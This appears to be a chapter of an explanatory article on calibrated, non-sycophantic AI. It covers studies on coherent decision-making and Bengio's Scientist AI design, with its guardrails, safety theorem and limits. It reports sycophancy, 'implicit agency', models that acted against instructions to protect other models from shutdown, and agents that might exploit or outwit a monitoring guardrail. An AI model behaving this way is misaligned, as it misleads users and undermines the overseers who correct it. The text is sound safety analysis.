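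In the evaluation, people who read the model's text made much better calibrated predictions than people who read text from a model trained only to be factually correct, and their predictions were about as accurate or better. With simulated readers, the benefit extended to scientific and biomedical questions. It also extended to biographies, which the model had not been trained on. When writing about the racing car designer Rory Byrne, the model gave 75% confidence to a claim about the teams he had worked for, while the comparison model recounted his whole career without expressing any doubt.

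### Training the action as well as the belief

A model can estimate a probability accurately and still choose the wrong action. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested the step from probability to action separately and trained models to do it better.

They took 10 cases from each of 20 public datasets, on subjects such as loans, hospital readmissions and machine failures, and wrote them out in prose. They tested six small models from Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series, with between 2 and 12 billion parameters. Each model first estimated the probability of an event five times from the evidence alone, and they treated the average as its belief. In a new conversation, the model received the same evidence along with the costs of the two possible errors, and had to state a probability and choose an action.

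One case concerns a 27-year-old student who has no scholarship and failed all nine courses in the first two semesters. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to help before the student drops out costs 1,000. The threshold for offering support is therefore a dropout risk of 100 / (100 + 1,000) = 0.091. The table uses a model's risk estimate of 70% (an invented figure) and shows the result with these costs and with the two costs swapped, as in another version of the test.

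| | Missed dropout costs ten times as much | Needless support costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| Expected cost of support | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 |
| Expected cost of holding back | 0.7 × 1,000 = 700 | 0.7 × 100 = 70 |
| Better action | Offer support | Hold back |

The right action changes although the student's situation has not. The 70% should stay the same, because costs are not evidence about the student. A model can fail here in two ways:

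- **Belief distortion.** The stated probability changes when only the stakes have changed, for example from 70% to 90%. Yamin and colleagues measure the average size of this shift, and allow for the random variation in a model's replies.
- **Belief-conditional decision error.** The action contradicts the probability stated in the same reply, as when a model says 70% and holds back in the left-hand column. The measure is the share of decisions that do this.

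The prompts used five pairs of costs, with thresholds of 0.091, 0.167, 0.5, 0.833 and 0.909. Each pair appeared in eight framings, including an insurance policy, a bet and a choice between a flat fee and a fee that depends on the outcome. None of the prompts included the threshold. With two repetitions, each model made 16,000 decisions for each style of prompt.

Before training, the models did badly at a simple calculation. When they answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted their stated probabilities, and larger models were hardly better. The costs also shifted their stated probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation.

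### What the training changed

Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on examples that paired each model's original belief with the action that minimises expected cost. This is still imitation learning, but the decisions came from a formula. Some models learned to give short answers and others to write out the calculation.

Short-answer training reduced decision errors in all six models and cut belief distortion to between 2 and 12 points. The procedure the models learned also worked on five subjects absent from training, where the error rate was at most 3 points higher than on familiar subjects for five models and lower for the sixth. But when training had left out a whole family of framings, such as bets and trading contracts, the models often failed to recognise the same problem in different words and still chose wrongly in 16–43% of those cases.

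Belief distortion showed the opposite pattern. It barely rose with new framings but was two to three times as large on new subjects.

Models trained to write out the calculation made the most coherent decisions overall. Three of them erred in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar framings, but before training they had erred in only 5–8% when asked to reason step by step. With an unfamiliar family of framings, two of the three did worse after training than before. Asking a capable model to reason step by step may therefore be enough.

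Another test replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In the student's case, a remark that the intervention takes about 45 minutes might replace the cost of needless support. The model was supposed to state a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision. Untrained models giving short answers identified the situation correctly in 11–43% of cases. After training, the smallest Gemma model did so in 85% of cases, and the others in at least 93%.

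The same models still chose the wrong action in 12–27% of the cases where both costs were present. Yamin and colleagues therefore combined two trained models. One checked whether any cost was missing and passed complete cases to the other, which was trained only to make decisions. The pair handled 88–99% of all cases correctly for five of the six models, compared with 78–94% for a single trained model across all six.

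### Coherent decisions from bad beliefs

A model can pass both of Yamin and colleagues' tests and still give bad advice. Suppose the student's true risk of dropping out is 60%, but the model estimates it at 5% whether or not it has seen the costs. Because 5% is below the 9.1% threshold, the model recommends withholding support. It passes both tests because the costs did not change its estimate and its recommendation follows from that estimate. But withholding support costs 600 on average, compared with 40 for offering it.

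The training could not correct this, because it never used the actual outcomes in the datasets as targets. Yamin and colleagues also write that their measures certify "coherence rather than accuracy". A reward such as Damani and colleagues' addresses accuracy by comparing stated probabilities with outcomes. Training for both coherence and accuracy seems natural, but neither study did so.

The tests also did not include users who hoped for a particular answer, which is the pressure that produces sycophancy. Neither a user's hope that a mole is harmless nor the harm of missing a cancer is evidence about whether the mole is cancerous. A model that has learned to keep its probability steady when the stakes change might also keep it steady when the user hopes for good news, but this has yet to be tested.

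### How coherent larger models are

Frontier models do better than small ones at matching their actions to their stated beliefs. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues developed a test that works without knowing how bad a model considers each kind of error. They asked models for the probability that a patient was ill and, separately, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability includes everything the model has inferred, also knowing the decision should not help predict who is ill. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients a 30% chance of illness but treats only one group, and that group turns out to be sicker. The model's decisions then used information that its stated probability left out. The researchers found such discrepancies across four kinds of medical problem, but they were small for the strongest models.

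*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used models' decisions to estimate how heavily they weighed different outcomes. For example, a model that diagnoses an illness whenever the illness's probability exceeds 20% is acting as if a missed case were four times as bad as a false alarm. The paper estimated such ratios for GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks, where the models could also decline to decide. The models were substantially but not perfectly consistent. All of them had difficulty describing the ratios that explained their own decisions and adopting different ones when asked.

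Probabilities should also agree with one another. If a model gives a 70% chance that a claim is supported and a 60% chance that it isn't, it will lead to different actions depending on how somebody phrases the question. A model can do well on calibration tests and still have this problem, because the tests usually ask each question in only one form. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) checked 480 pairs of opposite statements, whose probabilities should add up to 100%. For Jev, TypeSafe's commercial model trained for calibrated decisions, the sum was off by 6.4 percentage points on average. For Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose model, it was off by 12.2 points when the model stated its probabilities and 29.3 points when the researchers read them from its next-token predictions. They also cite another study in which GPT-5 passed this kind of test almost perfectly.

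Models newer than GPT-5 may be more coherent. It is more worrying that models have trouble adopting a user's judgment of how bad each outcome would be, because a model that reasons consistently from someone else's judgment will still give the user the wrong advice.

### Whose costs should count

Users rarely say how bad each error would be, so an assistant has to make assumptions about this when it recommends something. Yamin and colleagues' medical tests suggest that current models make such assumptions but can't reliably report them. After RLHF, these assumptions could reflect what raters approved of or what demonstrators considered normal.

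The benchmark with the student requires a model to refuse to decide whenever a cost is missing, which would be too strict for ordinary advice. If the risk of dropout is 70% and a missed dropout costs 1,000, offering support is the better choice unless needless support costs more than 0.7 × 1,000 / 0.3, or about 2,330. Almost anyone would offer support that takes 45 minutes. An assistant can often work out that every plausible cost leads to the same action, and recommend that action.

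The assistant can also say when its advice would change. For a mole with a 5% chance of being dangerous, a visit to the doctor is worthwhile if missing a cancer would be more than 19 times as bad as a needless visit (0.95 / 0.05 = 19). Most users could immediately say whether it would be, although few could put a number on either harm. When reasonable people would disagree, as with a treatment that has serious side effects, the assistant should probably ask the user.

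Costs that fall on other people are a harder problem. A university pays for unnecessary support, while the student suffers most from dropping out. If the university deploys the assistant and sets the costs, even a perfectly coherent model will carry out the university's priorities. Similarly, when a user asks about a quarrel with a friend, the user's own costs leave out the friend's. Decision theory can show what follows from a set of costs, but neither it nor any of the training methods above determines whose costs to count. Someone has to choose, and at present the choice is often hidden in a reward or a set of example answers.

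### Whether people accept hedged advice

Calibrated advice helps only if people use it. To test how well the text supported predictions, Band and colleagues told their readers to ignore what they already knew about the answer. The results show that people can make good predictions from hedged text when they rely on it, but not whether people would choose such an assistant or follow its advice when they had hoped for a different answer.

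Reward models favour stated confidence, and people are more willing to return to an agreeable assistant, so an assistant that honestly answers "probably" could be rated lower and used less than one that confidently answers "yes". But shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment gave the pleasing assistant lower ratings once they saw the outcome, so people who regularly see the results of advice may come to value an assistant that expresses doubt accurately.

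Whether people accept hedged advice could depend a lot on its wording. If an AI gives only a 5% chance of harm, the user has to work out what to do. "It is probably harmless, but there is about a one in twenty chance that it isn't, so have it checked" gives both the probability and a clear recommendation. To find out whether people accept this kind of answer, researchers would have to give them confident and hedged versions of advice on real choices, then record what they did and how it turned out.

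## The Scientist AI proposal: predicting without pleasing or imitating

Most of the methods described so far start with a model trained to imitate human text, and many of them adjust a model that was also trained to please people. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, proposes using neither kind of training. His "Scientist AI" would be built around a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true.

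*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Scientist AI as a system that explains the world instead of acting in it to imitate or please people. Bengio and his colleagues wanted it to help scientists, check the actions of other AI agents, and make research on more capable AI safer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current design and adds formal definitions and a safety theorem. LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, is developing the system.

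### How training could create unintended aims

Bengio is concerned that training an AI to imitate people or win their approval can give it goals its developers never chose. People write in pursuit of goals, so a model that reproduces the patterns in their text may reproduce some of those goals, such as self-preservation. Training on approval then rewards whatever raters like, even when they have been flattered or deceived. In his September 2026 blog post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio gives sycophancy as the example most people have experienced.

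Bengio and colleagues call the result "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that nobody specified and that a system's answers may not reveal. Sycophancy by itself is weak evidence of implicit agency, because the amplification theorem explains how agreement becomes more common when training reweights a model's answers, without assuming that the model pursues any goal.

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio points to models that acted against instructions to protect other models from being shut down. He suspects they were imitating people, because protecting others like oneself is very human and it is hard to see how it would help the model earn rewards. This is plausible, but only an experiment that varied the training text could confirm it.

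### Recording who said what

The raw training text would be much the same as for today's models. Before training, a process called contextualisation would turn each source into one of two kinds of record. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements would become factual records. Everything else would become a "communication act", which records that a particular source said something, with details such as the date and place of publication. A flat-earth website would therefore enter the data only as evidence that somebody claimed the Earth is flat.

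The predictor has to explain these records. Whenever a source claims X, the possible explanations must include "X is true", alongside others such as a joke or a belief shared within a group. The data do not reveal whether X is true, so X is a latent variable whose probability the predictor must estimate. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes which latent statements to consider.

The target of training is the Bayesian posterior:

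P(statement | context, data)

The posterior is the probability obtained by starting with a broad range of possible causal models of the world, favouring those with short descriptions, and reweighting them by how well they explain the data. The training penalty is zero only if the predictor matches the posterior on every question, and in practice the predictor could only approximate it. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest because its answers don't depend on the effects they might have, but it can still be wrong if the data are poor.

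If 70% of writers repeat a misconception, an AI trained to imitate them repeats it 70% of the time. The Scientist AI predictor should assign a 70% probability to the statement that a writer will repeat the misconception. If other evidence contradicts the misconception, the predictor should assign a much lower probability to the misconception being true.

### "I believe the earth is flat"

When a user writes "I believe the earth is flat", the system records that this user said so. The sentence is evidence about two different things, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 2% of users believe the earth is flat, that half of them would say so in this conversation, and that one in a thousand other users would say it as a joke. The probability that this user believes it becomes

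(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.001) = 91%

Suppose also that the predictor initially assigns a one-in-a-billion probability to the earth being flat, and that users would be 40 times as likely to make the remark if the earth were flat.

| Statement | Before the remark | After the remark |
|---|---|---|
| This user believes the earth is flat | 2% | 91% |
| The earth is flat | 1 in a billion | 1 in 25 million |

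The remark is strong evidence about the speaker but almost no evidence about the earth. No rater scores the answer, so training doesn't reward the predictor for moving further towards the user's view than this evidence justifies. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* likewise says that a phrase such as "I believe" should not lead to sycophancy.

The predictor would take into account what knowledgeable users say. In the bridge example, it might initially give each of four years a 25% chance. If a user who is right about such dates 70% of the time names one of them, and that user's errors are spread evenly over the other three, the probability of the named year should rise to 70%. Consistency training, by contrast, teaches a model to keep its original answer.

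The hard part is recognising when people share a mistake. If the predictor treated each flat-earth remark as independent evidence, six remarks would raise the probability that the earth is flat from one in a billion to about 80%. It has to infer that the speakers got the idea from one another. Bengio expects it to do so because that explanation fits the rest of the data about the planet.

On many other questions, nearly all the data are statements people have made, so a widespread error might explain the data as well as the truth does. In Krestnikov's experiments, small models trained by imitation had no general bias toward correct solutions over ones that followed a consistent false rule. Scientist AI has a different training objective and might do better, but this result is a reason to test it on popular misconceptions that few measurements contradict.

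A product built on the predictor would also have to put the predictor's probabilities into words. If an ordinary assistant trained to win approval wrote the replies, it could still tell users what they hoped to hear.

### Training that ignores consequences

The design's second main requirement, consequence-invariance, is that developers may reward the predictor for explaining a fixed set of data, but not for any effects its predictions would have. The rule also applies to choosing between saved versions of the predictor, so a company would break it by releasing the version customers liked best.

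LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer playing for Brazil who wants to predict the result of the match. The player can predict accurately by forecasting a defeat and then playing badly. An AI rewarded for the accuracy of its future forecasts would have a similar incentive to make the world easier to predict. A predictor trained only on past records gets no reward for doing so.

The Scientist AI can still answer questions about consequences, including those of its own predictions. If people later record what happened, developers can add those records to the data for a new training run.

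Bengio and colleagues express the requirement as a symmetry. If possible futures that are equally likely under the starting assumptions are swapped, and the past is left unchanged, training should treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. They prove that the exact posterior has this symmetry.

In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences the direction. A predictor with the symmetry can't steer the number towards +5 from every starting point, because any pull towards +5 on one side comes with an equal pull towards −5 on the other. It could still steer the number towards zero, because swapping the two sides leaves zero in place.

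The requirement excludes several of the training methods from earlier sections:

| What training rewards | Does the reward depend on the output's effects? |
|---|---|
| A rater's approval | Yes, on the rater |
| A good outcome after the user acts, real or simulated | Yes, on the user |
| Accurate predictions by someone who reads the text | Yes, on the reader |
| A match with a known answer | No |
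| A good explanation of fixed data (Scientist AI) | No |

The proposal thus rejects hindsight feedback even though it led to better purchases in the simulated shop. Bengio objects that a system rewarded for good outcomes learns to bring about whatever the reward measures, which may differ from what people want. The predictor avoids this problem but never learns which outcomes are good, so people have to supply that information separately.

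### Withholding risky predictions

An accurate answer can be dangerous, so the surrounding software asks the predictor a second question before releasing one. It compares the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released with the probability if it is withheld:

added risk = log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

Here p₁ is the probability of harm after releasing the prediction, and p₀ is the probability after withholding it. The guardrail withholds the prediction from the user if the added risk reaches a chosen threshold.

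In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, and estimates a 30% chance that releasing that estimate would cause harm. If the chance of harm were 1% with the estimate withheld (an invented figure), the added risk, measured in log-odds, would be 3.75. With a threshold of 0.5 for added risk, the software would withhold the answer.

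Unlike the decision threshold in the first section, this rule uses the change in odds instead of expected cost. An answer that raised the probability of harm from 1% to 2% would add 0.70 and be withheld. One that raised it from 50% to 60% would add only 0.41 and be released, although the increase in probability is ten times as large.

The rule also assumes that saying nothing is the cautious choice. For the user with the mole, saying nothing could lead to a missed cancer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need a separate analysis.

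### The safety theorem

A predictor that had only partly learned the posterior might make errors that let harmful answers past the guardrail. The theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, defined as one that would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen amount even with the guardrail in place:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

The researchers sort randomly initialised predictors into narrow bands by their training penalty. R is the highest proportion of dangerous predictors in any band, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that proportion within a band. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

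The proof is short, because the overall chance is an average over the bands and no band can exceed C × R. Most of the argument therefore lies in the assumptions:

- Causing the harm takes many coordinated errors, so dangerous predictors are rare in every band.
- Training doesn't greatly favour dangerous predictors over others with a similar penalty. Consequence-invariance is meant to make this plausible.
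- The exact posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail.
- Nobody has chosen the data or the starting assumptions to produce harm.

The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's own estimates, so it gives no protection against hazards that the data don't reveal. It doesn't cover misuse or isolated honest mistakes.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate how small R might be with the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Serious harm to 100 users might require the guardrail to misjudge 100 replies to each user, or 10,000 replies in total. If each error occurred in 1% of predictors, independently of the others, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000 errors.

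The result would be very different if the errors had a common cause. A single flaw, such as underestimating the risk of any reply that sounds kind, could produce all 10,000 errors. If 1% of predictors had that flaw, 1% would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that their figures are only illustrative. But some reward models consistently give higher scores to confident language, which shows that trained models can make the same kind of error repeatedly.

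R and C are also very hard to measure. Finding many dangerous predictors in a band would disprove a claim that R is small, but failing to find any would not prove it. Randomly initialised networks hardly ever have a low training penalty, so ordinary sampling would reveal little about the bands that contain useful predictors.

The theorem therefore states precisely what would have to be true for the design to be safe, but it isn't yet evidence that any particular system would be safe.

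### From probabilities to actions

In the mole example, the predictor would supply only the 5%. The ratings of how bad each outcome would be and the rule for choosing an action would stay in separate code that people can inspect and change. By contrast, the studies of coherent decisions in the previous section trained models to choose the action as well.

The same approach can produce an agent. For each possible action, software can use the predictor to estimate how likely it is to achieve the user's goal without violating a safety goal, then carry out the action with the highest probability. In the interview, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours mentions an old criticism of the plan, that turning the predictor into an agent would be too easy. Bengio accepts that this can be done and now presents it as the next stage of the research.

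This brings back the problem of optimising too hard against an imperfect judge. Suppose 100 of the actions an agent considers are harmful, and the guardrail has a 1% chance of missing each one. If the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one harmful action gets through. If harmful shortcuts also tend to be the most effective, the agent will probably choose one if any get through.

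Bengio's answer is to have the system estimate how reliable its own probabilities are and reject an action when those probabilities are too uncertain. This would help with errors that the system can recognise as doubtful, but not with confident ones. He would also train the part that chooses actions and the guardrail together, in one network, so that the part choosing actions doesn't learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. The 2026 theorem doesn't cover agents built on the predictor, which LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes as current research.

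### Predictions that change what they predict

A published forecast can affect the outcome even if the system that makes it is not an agent. Suppose voters trust the system so much that a candidate has a 90% chance of winning if the system forecasts at least 50%, and a 10% chance otherwise. Forecasts of 90% and 10% would both be accurate. If drivers avoid a road whenever the system predicts a traffic jam on it, there might be no accurate forecast.

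In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested making predictions about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no influence. The 2026 design instead asks what would happen if the system released a particular forecast, using the do(…) notation introduced earlier. A forecast q is consistent if

q = P(outcome | do(release q))

When several forecasts are consistent, the surrounding software chooses between them using a published or otherwise auditable rule, such as picking the one with the lowest risk of harm. This takes the choice away from the predictor, but somebody still has to make it. In the election example, choosing the forecast largely means choosing the winner, so it would be better to withhold the forecast.

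### Deciding which records are facts

The design depends on labelling records correctly. The 2026 paper specifies what the labelling must achieve but does not provide a finished method. Treating doubtful sources as communication acts is a sensible default, but if a faulty measurement were labelled as fact, the predictor would have to treat it as true and adjust its other beliefs to fit.

The boundary between verified facts and claims people have made isn't entirely clear, even in the proposal's own examples. The paper treats published scientific theories as claims, but gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact. LawZero's explanation counts the statement that smoking increases the risk of lung cancer as factual. Few people would dispute either, but the labellers would have to decide which other scientific claims to label as facts.

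The factual form might lose its meaning in subjects such as psychology or history, where factual records are scarce. The predictor might learn that "X is true" means roughly "well-informed people say X". Bengio and colleagues expect to prevent this by requiring the predictor to consider the truth of every claim, since one fact can explain many people's statements, translations and measurements at once, but they present this as an assumption to test. They also accept that a network might contain knowledge it can't express in words, which no question would reveal.

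### Cost, timing and the lack of experiments

The predictor could use the same kinds of neural network as current models, so Bengio doesn't expect training to cost much more. But the safety argument requires developers to train the predictor from scratch, without a pretrained language model. A developer who used a Scientist AI of similar ability to monitor an existing agent would therefore pay for two large models. Bengio thinks a specialised guardrail could be smaller, though he accepts that a more capable agent might outwit it. An agent built on the design would need about as much computing power as the leading models.

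Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. That is a large sum for a research nonprofit, but AI companies are together spending hundreds of billions of dollars. Bengio plans to build a convincing small version and persuade companies or governments to pay for a large one. It is uncertain whether that can happen before much more capable agents are in wide use. He argues that the stakes justify trying, alongside efforts to improve existing systems.

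LawZero doesn't seem to have published any experiment with a trained Scientist AI. In late November 2026, its *Research* page listed one empirical paper, which tested whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their internal activity. The list was incomplete, since it left out the 2026 safety paper, but that paper leaves testing to future work.

Bengio has described two kinds of planned experiment to test whether the method makes models more honest without making them less capable. One is to train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch. The other is to continue training an existing model with the new objective and relabelled data, which is cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantees.

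A useful test for sycophancy would compare a small Scientist AI with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text. Researchers could ask both models each question alone, then add a wrong suggestion from an uninformed user, and then a correct one from a reliable source. If the design works as intended, the Scientist AI's probabilities should barely change after the wrong suggestion but change a lot after the correct one.
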